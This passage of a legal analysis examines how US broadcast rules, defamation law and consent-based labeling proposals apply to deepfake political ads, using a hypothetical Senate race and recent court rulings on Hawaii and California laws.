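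The Eighth Circuit denied a rehearing. Kohls and Franson's case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., which runs X. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported that in 2025 a judge paused X's free speech claims while the Kohls appeal was pending. X could still argue that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from most liability for what users post. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge later rejected that claim because X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes with the intent to influence an election, and so had no reason to fear prosecution.

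### Who can refuse an ad

Section 315 of the Communications Act bars stations from censoring an ad in which a legally qualified candidate appears as the sponsor. A related section requires commercial stations to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. A station can decline to sell ads in a state or local race, but if it sells time to one candidate, it has to offer her opponents equal opportunities and can't accept or reject their ads based on content.

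Suppose a state adopted Etzioni's rule as law. Lee, a hypothetical candidate for the US Senate, buys a 30-second ad on a local television station. In it, a synthetic version of her opponent, Ortiz, promises to close the county hospital. Ortiz never said this and did not agree to the depiction, and the ad has no label. Lee appears at the end to say she approves the message.

The station has to run the ad unchanged. The state cannot order the station to refuse it, because federal law overrides state law. Ortiz cannot successfully sue the station for defamation either, since the Supreme Court held in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959) that stations are not liable for ads they may not censor. The state could still try to fine Lee for omitting the label, because section 315 limits stations and not candidates. Ortiz could also sue Lee, but neither step would necessarily take the ad off the air before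 the election.

Suppose a super PAC buys airtime for the same 30-second ad, without Lee's appearance at the end. The station can refuse the ad, ask for a label or run it unchanged. If it runs the ad, it can be liable for defamation, especially if Ortiz's lawyers have already sent proof that she never made the promise, so it has a reason to insist on a label. Section 315 would not prevent the state from ordering the station to refuse the ad, but the First Amendment still might.

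The rules for other outlets differ:

| Outlet | Lee's own ad | The super PAC's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast station | Must run it uncensored | May refuse it |
| Cable company, in local slots it sells | May not censor it | May refuse it |
| Streaming service | May refuse it | May refuse it |
| Social media platform | May refuse it | May refuse it |

The rules for satellite television resemble those for broadcasters. The law is less settled on whether the no-censorship rule applies to national cable channels that sell their own ads.

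A platform is free to refuse an ad, but a state can't necessarily force it to. AB 2655 required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates, and Mendez held that Section 230 overrode it, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026.

Outside groups paid for most of the advertising in the largest Senate races, so stations could have applied Etzioni's rule to most of those ads without a new law. But they would have risked losing the sponsors' money.

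### Is existing law enough?

Critics argue that politicians can already sue for defamation. A public figure has to prove that a false statement of fact damaged her reputation, and that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Knowledge, usually the hardest part to prove, may be the easiest with a deepfake because the sponsor knows the scene never happened.

It would be hard to show that the scene is defamatory. Mike Mazzei never hugged Hillary Clinton in the Oval Office, but a hug is not normally a disgrace, even if Republican primary voters dislike it. Peggy Flanagan's pile of cash looks more like exaggeration than a factual claim. Talarico might complain about the admiring remarks his synthetic version made between real posts. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that an altered quotation can support a defamation claim if it materially changes the meaning of what the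 person said. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether those remarks did.

Defamation law also does nothing about a flattering fake, such as an invented endorsement, and a lawsuit usually ends long after the election. Existing law is therefore a poor substitute for a label, although it would cover some of the worst cases. Hawaii's lawyers had conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation, and Park used this overlap against the state.

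Critics also object that "AI" is hard to define. The Hawaii decision partly supports them, but Park was troubled by the term "digital technology", which the law left undefined and which could include any small alteration to an image. She contrasted it with "artificial intelligence", which the law did define.

The satire objection is the strongest of the three. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) called the Hawaii ruling an important victory for satirical commentary. A parody often works because it looks real for a few seconds, and a label from the first frame spoils the surprise. Supporters can reply that a sponsor who buys airtime already has to interrupt the joke to say who paid for it. That reply is convincing for a super PAC's television ad, but much less so for a comedian who posts a video for free.

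Supporters argue more broadly that a short factual notice informs voters and leaves the ad's message intact. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) defended AB 2839, and Mendez records that the state asked him to apply the milder test for campaign disclosure. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) describes the group's brief supporting the law. However, AB 2839 was a poor test of the argument because it banned most of the speech it covered and offered the label only as an exception. A law requiring a modest label on paid ads, with a fine for omitting it, would be closer to the notice requirement in *Citizens United*.

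### Does the consent trigger help?

A consent test would help in court because it is clear. Sponsors would not have to predict how voters will react, and officials would have less room to favour one party. A law could also let only the depicted person and one public agency bring cases, which would answer Mendez's complaint about lawsuits by strangers.

Whether a consent rule discriminates by viewpoint is less clear. In practice, the label would fall mainly on attack ads, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Vidal v. Elster* (2024). Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for T-shirts, and federal law required Donald Trump's consent to use his name. The Court held that the requirement was neutral because it applied to praise and criticism alike. The decision helps Etzioni's rule only somewhat, because the Court relied on the history of trademark law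 and Elster could still sell his shirts without the registration.

The right of publicity also depends on consent. It lets people control the use of their name, face or voice, mostly in commerce. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), a television station filmed and broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire 15-second human cannonball act. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing, because the broadcast threatened his ability to earn a living from the act. Politicians do not sell tickets to their speeches, and courts generally give political uses of a person's likeness much more freedom than product advertisements. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) compared AB 2839 with likeness and impersonation laws but, according to Mendez, conceded that AB 2839 was broader.

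The consent trigger's main legal weakness is that it doesn't match the harm that courts recognise. Mendez and Park both accepted that a state may protect voters from deception, but Etzioni's rule would require a label on a parody that deceives nobody and exempt a deceptive video of a candidate if she had approved it. Under strict scrutiny, a judge could object to both results.

Legislators could solve the first problem by requiring a label only if the depiction is realistic and the person did not consent. That would still cover Mazzei's hug but not Blakeman's dunk. Extending the rule to misleading ads that show no real person, such as one with a fabricated riot, would protect more voters but restrict more speech and be harder to defend.
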